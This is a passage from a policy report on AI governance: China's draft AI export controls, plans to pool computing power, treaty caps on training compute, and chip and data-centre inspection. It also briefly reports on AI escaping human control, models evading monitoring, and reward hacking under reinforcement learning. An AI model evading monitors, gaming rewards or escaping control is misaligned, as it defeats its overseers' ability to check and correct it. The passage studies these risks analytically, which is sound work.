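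The most powerful models would also need licences. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) gives three thresholds: two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 10²⁶ operations of training, or a ranking in the world's top ten. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take nearly ten months to perform that many operations. The American rule that China's commerce ministry attacked in January 2025 used the same training threshold for its controls on AI models, and it also exempted open-weight ones.

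Press accounts differ on how widely the thresholds would apply. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) links them to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. Shivam treats large models as a separate category, so the thresholds would cover more of them.

Foreign users could still get Chinese AI in several ways:

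| How a foreign user gets the technology | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface | No control |
| By downloading a model that is already public | No control |
| By working with a Chinese company on open-source AI | Automatic licence after registration |
| From a covered model on a Chinese provider's own servers abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
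| By running a covered, unpublished model on the user's own servers | Ordinary licence |

The ministries took comments until November 15 and had apparently not issued a final list by early December. One part has applied since October 16, requiring exporters to register transfers of any of the 40 technologies in advance, including transfers already under way on that date. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks the government is collecting data before deciding what to license.

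### Open access under government control

The commerce ministry says it proposed AI export controls because openness needs a security limit. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson warned that terrorists or criminals could use AI that writes and modifies malicious code to attack power grids, defence companies and government systems. The ministry also says that the export control list does not target any country and that regular revisions are normal.

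Security plausibly explains why hacking tools and AI agents in defence are on the list, but not why the 12 solar technologies and the flash memory designs are. Those look more like protection of an industrial lead. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told Boston 25 News that the draft could also be a response to Western sovereignty requirements.

The exemptions make the draft compatible with much of what China has promised. Users keep the public models they have downloaded, which is more than an American company offers when it sells access to a closed model. Access to future models is less certain, because the full exemption covers only technology that is already public, and a company may have to register a new model before publishing it. Automatic licensing should make this a formality, but the government would know about the release beforehand and could tighten the procedure. A country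 that had built its services on Chinese models could then keep the old versions but lose access to improved ones.

Many countries could not run the largest models anyway. A model with two trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes if each parameter occupies one byte, so just loading it requires the memory of at least seven B300 chips. Most of the countries that WAICO wants to help would probably use such a model through a Chinese company's website or servers, which would leave the company, and through it the Chinese government, in control.

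Open access also depends on Chinese companies being able to afford it. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, points out in the CEIAS collection that a company can't charge much for a model that anyone can download. Chinese developers have made world-class models but have earned almost no visible profit from them. If investors lose patience, these companies could stop publishing their best models even without an order from Beijing.

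## The case for sharing computing power between countries

Countries that cannot afford to train advanced AI models alone might be able to do it together. Training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or thirty, so each partner that joins lowers the bill for the others. Inference costs rise with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) extends past trends to estimate that in 2028 the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the largest computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. Ten equal partners could buy such a cluster for about $2 billion each, though a developer that wants to keep up needs several training runs and many experiments a year.

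The idea of sharing computing power has gained political support among middle powers, states that have some influence in AI but cannot match the United States or China alone. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for an alliance of such states in January 2026. The National's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026) reports that by September, British lawmakers and officials were discussing how to pool their AI strengths with other countries. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that the EU start a club with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea.

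No group of countries sharing computing power could match American spending. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. It argues that scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars each will change little, and that middle powers should focus on regulated uses where control matters more than price.

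Proposals for sharing follow three main designs:

| | Joint research centre | Jointly owned developer | Access fund or exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member states, on an agreed scale | Governments, with companies or investors | Donor governments and companies |
| Who owns the hardware | The centre or its host states | The developer and its shareholders | The cloud companies and computing centres that supply the time |
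| Who allocates time | A council of members, advised by scientists | The developer's managers or the leading government | The fund's board or each supplier |
| Who can be excluded | Non-members, and projects that reviewers reject | Rival states, and partners who paid for less access | Users whom a donor or an exporting government refuses |

### A joint research centre

The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. European states founded it in the 1950s because accelerators had become too expensive for most national budgets. Members pay roughly according to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council.

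Abecassis and colleagues propose adapting this for AI. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their access to the resulting models would depend on how much they gave. Most of the training would happen at a few central sites, because chips train a model more efficiently when they are close together. The plan does not say which countries would join, and members would decide whether to license the models or publish them.

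The plan also depends on attracting researchers. According to the plan, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who grew up in those countries and now work for American companies. The 87 might have a reason to join, but the figure doesn't show how many would give up their current jobs to do so.

CERN is an imperfect model for a shared AI centre because its research has little military use. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that rivals can share a particle accelerator but would not trust one another with advanced AI, which they could steal and use as a weapon. Such a centre would probably have to keep its best models secret and vet its staff, which would make it less attractive to academic researchers.

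### How EuroHPC divides costs and time

Europe already shares supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which the EU and a group of states founded in 2018. It has 14 supercomputers and 19 "AI factories", centres that help researchers and companies use these machines for AI. The European Union's 2021 regulation on EuroHPC and the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which added AI gigafactories, set out who pays and who owns what:

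| Type of machine | Most the EU pays | Who pays the rest | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end | 50% of purchase and running costs | Host state or states | EuroHPC |
| Mid-range | 35% of purchase and running costs | Host state or states | EuroHPC and the hosts |
| Industrial | 35% of the purchase cost | Companies | EuroHPC, alone or with the companies |
| AI gigafactory | 17% of the investment in computing equipment | States, which at least match the EU, and companies | EuroHPC owns the part the EU paid for |

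The EU gets computing time in proportion to what it pays. For a gigafactory, it can also buy time in advance instead of owning equipment. Host states keep the remaining time on the supercomputers they help pay for, and states that host a machine together agree on how to divide that time.

EuroHPC's governing board sets the rules for the EU's share. Researchers normally propose a project, which other experts review. Access is free for publicly funded research, while commercial users pay market prices and can take at most 20% of the EU's time. If the EU paid for half of a machine, commercial users could get at most 10% of its total time this way. The board can also reserve time for strategic projects. In autumn 2026 it reserved time for Destination Earth, a detailed digital model of the planet, according to documents from EuroHPC JU.

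Membership of EuroHPC JU depends on a country's wider relations with the EU. EuroHPC JU reports that Switzerland joined in 2019 but had to rejoin, as the 38th participating state, after the EU readmitted it to its research and digital programmes. A country can therefore lose access to shared machines because of a dispute unrelated to computing.

Canada joined EuroHPC as its 39th participating state in October 2026. Its researchers and companies can now apply to use JUPITER, a German machine that the Canadian AI minister, Evan Solomon, called computing power "no one can build alone", according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* reports that Canada contributes through the €99.3 million it is paying into the EU's research programme over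 four years. That is a low price for access to some of the world's largest public machines, but Canadians must compete for time on them. Canada cannot host a EuroHPC supercomputer because the regulation requires these to be in EU member states. Solomon is open to linking a planned Canadian machine, part of a C$890 million programme, to the network.

EuroHPC has a good record of building supercomputers. All its operational machines were in the November 2026 TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and JUPITER was in the top ten, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The next large machine, Alice Recoque in France, has been delayed from 2026 to 2027. The ranking measures speed on a standard calculation, not how long researchers wait for computing time or whether they can train competitive AI models.

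### Three states and one machine

Suppose three states together buy a machine with 10,000 chips. State A pays 50%, B pays 30% and C pays 20%. If they bought separately, they would have 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 chips. Each has a training job that would keep its own chips busy for 100 days. A can start on day 1, B on day 51 and C on day 81, so with separate machines they would finish on days 100, 150 and 180.

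On the shared machine, the states take turns using all 10,000 chips. If doubling the number of chips halves the time, A needs 50 days, B 30 and C 20, so they finish on days 50, 80 and 100. All three get their results much sooner for the same money, and each uses the share of time it paid for.

Now suppose an emergency means that B needs to start on day 31, when A still has 20 days of work left. The states could respond in several ways:

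| Rule | A finishes | B finishes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its place | day 50 | day 80 |
| They split the machine 50:30 until A finishes | day 62 | day 80 |
| B goes first | day 80 | day 60 |

C starts on day 81 in every case. Splitting the machine in proportion to payment is the worst choice here, even though it sounds fair, because it delays A by 12 days without helping B finish any sooner. If B goes first, B finishes 20 days sooner and A finishes 30 days later. The members cannot settle this dispute by comparing contributions, because neither state has used more than its share. They need a rule about urgency before an emergency happens, perhaps one that gives A some of B's time later in compensation.

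EuroHPC has part of such a rule. The EU can demand direct access to the machines for health, climate and other emergencies, or for its security and defence. But states that host a machine together must settle their own disputes over their share of its computing time.

Even in the slowest case in the table, A finishes sooner than the 100 days it would need with its own 5,000 chips. The states in this example therefore disagree only about how to divide a gain. That gain depends on the states needing the machine at different times. If all three used it around the clock to run public services, each would get only the capacity it had paid for. Sharing a machine therefore suits training and research better than everyday inference.

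### An alliance led by the United States

Belfield proposes a partnership in which the US government, its allies and leading technology companies train the most advanced AI models together. Members could include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and EU countries such as France and the Netherlands. The proposal is based on the F-35 fighter programme, where a partner's payments affect how much technology it receives, which contracts its companies can bid for and how early it gets the aircraft. The partnership would start with a pilot project and order the next generation of chips for it in advance.

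One reason for the United States to involve its allies is to share the costs, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It also needs their resources, including Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and Canadian electricity. In return, the allies would have limited influence. Belfield expects the United States to consult them but make the main decisions itself, and to keep the computing clusters on its own territory under its own security services.

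Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a purely national one, with 1 as the best:

| | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied partnership ranks first on five of the seven tests, mainly because several democratic governments would have to discuss the project and it would be harder for one leader to use it secretly. But these ranks are one researcher's judgements, and they cannot simply be added up, because a project that never starts has none of the other advantages. The high rank for legitimacy is also open to doubt, since one government would have the final say.

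An ally worried about another cut-off like that of June 2026 would care most about where the finished model is kept. Belfield considers letting members connect to a central system, or sending copies to licensed organisations in each country. Only the copies would keep working if Washington closed the connection. As a precedent, Belfield mentions that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project, but the United States refused them access to the bomb after the war.

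### A developer without the United States

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes what it would take for middle powers to own a leading AI developer. The EU, Canada and Australia would form the core, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. The project would cost about $500 billion over four years. Around $275–300 billion of that would buy about 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them. Another $65 billion would pay for staff, and $80 billion would go on energy subsidies and other payments to keep the support of voters and host regions.

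This is far more than the $20.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for a leading cluster in 2028, mostly because Leicht estimates the cost of a whole AI developer over several years. Leicht admits that the figures are rough guesses.

Governments would own the company, much as European states backed the aircraft maker Airbus, and could sell shares if it succeeded. Experienced AI researchers would run it, and a senior official from each country would deal with that country's government. Other states could pay for guaranteed access but would not get full voting rights. Leicht expects the United States to tempt individual members away with better offers, so members would commit most of their resources at the start and lose them if they left.

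Leicht rejects cheaper versions of the plan. If Washington withholds the best models, a company that stays a few months behind them will not give its members what they need. If Washington doesn't, members can buy American models. This argument leaves out temporary cut-offs like that of June 2026, when a weaker model could have kept many services running for a small fraction of $500 billion. The argument is stronger for uses such as network defence, where a second-best model may not be enough. Leicht also doubts that governments will ever pay for the full project.

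### Access for countries with no machines to pool

The 150 or more countries with virtually no AI computing power have little to contribute to a joint centre. In September 2024 a United Nations advisory body proposed a global fund for AI to help them. Governments and companies would give money or computing time, and the fund would pass these on to developers in countries without enough capacity. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres set a target of $3 billion. The summit also produced a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic AI resources but doesn't require any government to supply chips. WAICO, the organisation China founded, also lets its members choose whether to supply computing power.

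If the fund spent a third of its $3 billion on renting H100s at an assumed $2 an hour, it could pay for about 57,000 chips for a year, or about 380 for each of 150 countries. A university could use that many to adapt an open-weight model to a local language, and a ministry could use them to run such a model, but they would be too few to train a leading model. Countries would also lose access to the chips when the money ran out.

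An exchange can work without a central fund. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan (2025) describe how AI laboratories and cloud providers combined their computing power to offer Apertus, an open-source Swiss language model, free of charge. According to the version of the essay in the Dhaka Courier, suppliers in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia could answer users' questions. Sharing this work is much easier than training a model jointly because each supplier can answer a question on its own. But users have no right to the service if the suppliers withdraw.

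### Whether pooling is too slow

The EU's gigafactories show how long a joint project can take. The Commission announced the plan in February 2025, and an informal call drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The Commission proposed the law it needed in July 2025, and the Council adopted it in January 2026. The formal competition opened in July 2026 and closed on November 12. EuroHPC expects to choose the winners by early 2027, and each site must start operating within 18 months of signing its contract. If the parties sign in mid-2027, the last sites could open at the end of 2028, nearly four years after the announcement. By contrast, the American company xAI said it took 122 days to build its first cluster of 100,000 chips in 2024.

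Much of the money is also uncertain. The plan is for up to seven sites and €30 billion, with at least €20 billion coming from private investors. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion is committed. This matches the EU's maximum contribution to the first phase, which is €100 million for each of four sites and €200 million for each of three larger ones. The EU could add €4 billion in the second phase, and national governments would at least match both sums.

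This delay is serious if democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure, as *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues. But pooling is only partly to blame, because projects backed by a single government can be slow too. As of October 2026, Canada had not chosen an operator for its national supercomputer, and Britain's next one is not due to start until 2028. Sharing existing machines can be much faster, as Canada's entry into EuroHPC shows.

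### Whether shared machines still depend on American chips

A shared centre would still have to buy its chips from American companies, as Abecassis and colleagues concede in their notes. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

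Countries that pool computing power depend on the same chip suppliers as they would if they built national centres. Pooling can help a little with price and delivery, because EuroHPC may negotiate joint contracts for AI processors that all the gigafactories can use. But a dispute with Washington could delay deliveries to every member, including those not involved in it.

Leicht proposes that members threaten to restrict supplies of the lithography machines and materials that American chip companies need if the United States blocks chip sales to the joint developer. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the sales to continue. Leicht calls this a very risky bet because it would use up leverage that members might need for other purposes. The threat would work best if it included South Korean memory and Japanese wafers, but Leicht thinks neither country would reliably join because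 both depend on the United States for their security.

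## The case for international limits and inspection of computing power

Pax Silica, WAICO and the EU's proposed laws all deal with who gets computing power, but none of them limits how powerful a model anyone may train with it. Some researchers consider the lack of such limits the most serious problem with governments acting separately. If advanced AI proved too dangerous to build, a government could stop its own companies but not those in other countries.

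A country that paused AI development alone would achieve little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both paused, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Companies have the same problem. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

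Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the risks of advanced AI. They fear that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, would escape human control and cause human extinction. They argue that even a 10% chance of this, roughly what many experts expect, would justify a strict treaty. The argument is much weaker if the risk is tiny, because such a treaty would also mean giving up useful AI. But a government that doesn't share their forecast could still want the means to restrain AI, and inspections would be harder to start in 2030 than today because chips are spreading and training is getting cheaper.

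### Why the proposals focus on computing power

Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled researchers, but data and algorithms are easy to copy and researchers can move abroad. Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them and refuse to sell them, and large numbers are hard to hide. Belfield expects that the largest training run of 2030 could use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses.

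Control is also easier because few companies make the chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control. The rules could also exempt ordinary electronics, since only about one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip. Regulators can know in advance how much compute a training run will use, whereas they usually learn what a model can do only after training.

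Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium, the difficult step in making a nuclear bomb. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, points out that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. This makes inspection harder, because inspectors who find 10,000 AI chips still have to work out what the chips are being used for, whereas finding highly enriched uranium in an undeclared building is good reason to suspect a weapons programme.

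### An inspection agency and a bargain over chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, is the usual model for an AI agency. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed that any project above a certain level of capability or computing power should answer to an international authority that could inspect it, audit it and restrict its use. Belfield's version would also help members share research and the benefits of AI. It would develop in five steps:

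1. National AI safety institutes test the most advanced models.
2. The institutes share their results and agree on good methods.
3. Governments turn those methods into common standards at international AI summits.
4. The agency checks whether companies follow the standards, at first by reading what they publish and later by monitoring chips remotely.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres.

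The nuclear precedent suggests that setting up inspections would take a long time. The IAEA did not have its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would start standard inspections in 2040. Belfield also planned to build on national rules such as the 2023 American executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

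An agency can report a violation but has little power to stop it. Belfield therefore adds a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Members would sell large numbers of advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. A state that broke the rules would keep its old chips but fall behind within a few years, and it could regain access by complying again. The agreement could start with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because they control the most important steps of production.

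O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes an agreement under which each member would regulate the most advanced AI on its own territory. To compensate members for the cost of regulation, countries that gained most from AI would share the benefits, for example through cheap access to models, computing power for inference, or cash. All members would withhold chips and cloud computing from states that might otherwise undercut the rules, so that outsiders could not profit by leaving AI unregulated.

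A central body would write the safety standards, but each government would put them into its own law. Experts from that body and from other member states would check the results, and the most powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A government that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to chips.

O'Keefe worries that a government could accept shared chips or models and then leave the agreement. Members could prevent this by keeping the hardware at home and providing access over the internet, but the recipients would then be as dependent as the British firms that lost access to two American models in June 2026. O'Keefe also expects the plan to work best while private companies develop most advanced AI. Governments would probably be more lenient with their own military projects.

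### Caps on the size of training runs

Some researchers want to ban training above a fixed number of operations. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China, with these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
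| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in a monitored facility |

People could keep using existing models. But developers could not train a new one as large as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 whose training took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴, so a small group that wasn't being inspected would have little chance of breaking the ban.

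Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability to a third each year. After three years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 3.7 × 10²², and the same 16 chips could train it in ten weeks. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI models more capable or makes violations harder to detect. It would exempt specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Officials would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which might be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

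Without the research ban, the cap on operations would soon lose most of its effect. But the ban is the hardest part of the treaty to accept, because governments would decide what computer scientists may study. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They suggest starting with measures to build trust and adding the strict limits later.

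Nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and the proposed caps differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international agreements, four of which set a cap. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest, at 10²⁴ operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow 10²⁵. Aguirre would allow 10²⁷, as would Miotti and colleagues.

### What inspectors could find in 2026

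To enforce any of these agreements, officials would have to track new chips, monitor known data centres and find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two tasks are technically feasible, but that finding hidden sites is almost impossible when they are small.

A registry would give every new AI chip an identity number and record each sale. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded owner would be responsible. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start with. A worldwide registry in 2026 would also need reports from Huawei and SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips.

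Registering the chips that companies have already sold would be harder. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips, of which researchers can trace 15.7 million to an owner. Ordinary companies probably own most of the others, but around a million could remain unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the chip's location may not be. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

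At a known data centre, inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and repeat part of a declared training run to check that the result matches. If they still had doubts, they could have the power switched off. These methods could provide good evidence about a site that admits inspectors, but companies and armies would have to trust the inspectors with secrets. The Soviet Union objected to on-site inspections during the Cold War, so the first arms-control agreements relied on satellites and other methods that needed no permission.

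Chips could also report their location. A trusted server would send a coded message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds would prove that the answering device was less than 300 kilometres away. A slow reply would prove much less, since the network might be busy. The owner must also be unable to copy the chip's secret key, or another machine could answer in its place.

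Other hardware features could slow the connections between chips so much that the chips are useless for large training runs, or disable a chip unless a regulator keeps renewing its licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) considers using software updates and licences to restrict existing chips to inference, though making them bad enough at training may take more development work. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues still regarded remote checks as immature and wanted inspectors to have physical access. For now, these features could help honest owners prove what they are doing, but nobody has shown that they would withstand a government determined to defeat them.

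Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers are unusual for a building that size. Joshua Clymer's automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Electricity records don't help much with small sites, because 10,000 to 30,000 known data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts.

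These results are for owners who are not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. How serious that is depends on the cap. At 40% of top speed, hidden H100s would reach the proposed limits in these times:

| Cap (operations) | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
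| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

With today's methods, inspectors have a reasonable chance of enforcing the highest cap on computing power. They would probably miss some violations of the lowest cap, although it leaves the widest margin of safety if AI turns out to be dangerous.

### Whether to measure computing power or perplexity

Better algorithms have already made the higher caps less useful. Anthropic makes some of the world's most capable models, and most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. A cap of 10²⁷ would not have stopped any of those, though Anthropic's largest models may not be among them.

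In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Developers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the loss is

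L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

and perplexity is e^L when the logarithms are natural ones. Lower values mean better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and that a later model began producing major mathematical results at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

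Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits and not cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. That might require a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). A researcher quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers a limit on perplexity to one on computing power, because the perplexity limit would still apply if a company found a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the chips.

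On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal. They want to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and developers could raise the limits as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and that companies would use perplexity alongside other tests.

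Altman and Brockman did not say where to set the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. They relied on agreement among companies and gave governments no specific role. Hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block the training or release of a model.

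Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining to teach a model to reason, write code and complete tasks. This can make the model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability:

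| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable by this measure. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate their loss figures, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing what its developers want.

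The figures are also hard to compare. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. OpenAI measures loss on its internal code, which outsiders cannot see. An independent auditor with secret test documents could partly solve this problem, but the companies would have to let the auditor test their unreleased models.

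Kaplan would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. Companies would also wait before using a new model to develop its successor.

Kaplan's evidence against a limit based on perplexity alone is convincing, but a limit based on computing power has a similar weakness because it takes little account of how well a developer used its chips. Computing power is still the better way to decide whom to inspect, because satellites and sales records can reveal a large data centre without the owner's help, while an auditor cannot test an undeclared model. A workable agreement would probably use chips to find developers and tests of their models to decide what they may build. It would be more intrusive than a simple cap, since inspectors would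 need access to the models as well as the machines.

### Cheating, Chinese chips and unequal power

Sceptics argue that countries that kept an agreement would fall behind any that cheated. Supporters reply that inspectors need only make cheating risky. If satellites, electricity records and whistleblowers each independently had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden site, the site would have only a one in eight chance of escaping all three. The real chance of escape would be higher, because a government that hid its buildings would also choose its staff carefully.

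Catching a violator may be easier than punishing it. Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupting the project by other means if necessary. That threat might work against a small state, but it is much less believable between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. A treaty between them would therefore last only as long as each preferred it to an open contest.

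China's chip industry is a problem for plans that rely on withholding chips. Huawei reportedly planned to make enough Ascend chips in 2026 for 45 data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents each, although Belfield judged in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was years, if not decades, away. The United States and its allies can slow Chinese developers by refusing to sell them chips, but they cannot hold them to a cap this way. Belfield nevertheless expects an agency to begin without China, because of hostility between China and the United States and American fears of espionage.

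Scher and colleagues instead make China a joint leader of their treaty. They acknowledge that a common cap would end the American lead. That would give China a reason to join, but Washington might refuse for the same reason. Threatening China with export controls could also make agreement harder, because the threat gives Beijing another reason to build chip factories that it would later have to open to inspectors.

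The United States may be able to slow down more on its own than supporters of a treaty assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back their models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Limits on American computing power would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. This evidence supports moderate national rules, but it doesn't show that the United States could keep its lead through a stop of several years, which Scher and colleagues think safety may require.

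Many other countries would object that the agreements protect those already ahead. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have long complained that it lets a few states keep a dangerous technology and denies it to the rest. Belfield expects similar resentment from large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Supporters reply that American export controls already divide the world, and that an agreement would at least give excluded states a known way to obtain chips. O'Keefe would also let poorer members help decide which benefits they receive.

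This reply is convincing only if the benefits are as certain as the restrictions. Chip suppliers can refuse a sale immediately, while a promise to share AI may take years to produce anything. Members could reduce this imbalance by writing a specific amount of computing time into the treaty and delivering some of it before the restrictions began. A low cap on training is fairer in one respect, because it would hold back the leading American developers more than anyone else. But Scher and colleagues would initially give control of the treaty to an executive council of the United States and China, so other countries would have to accept limits that those two could change on their own.

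## Do the rival rules conflict?

A company that rents out AI chips may have to satisfy officials in Washington, Brussels and Beijing at once. In early December 2026, clear legal conflicts, in which a company cannot obey one government without disobeying another, were rare, though a new American rule on rented chips could soon create some. Market exclusion, in which a company can obey every government only by giving up some customers or suppliers, was common. Rivalry can also lead to technical incompatibility, in which the law allows a sale but the buyer's software runs badly on the seller's chips. Engineers can reduce incompatibility on their own, but only governments can end a legal conflict, by changing a rule or granting an exemption.

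### The AI Diffusion Rule

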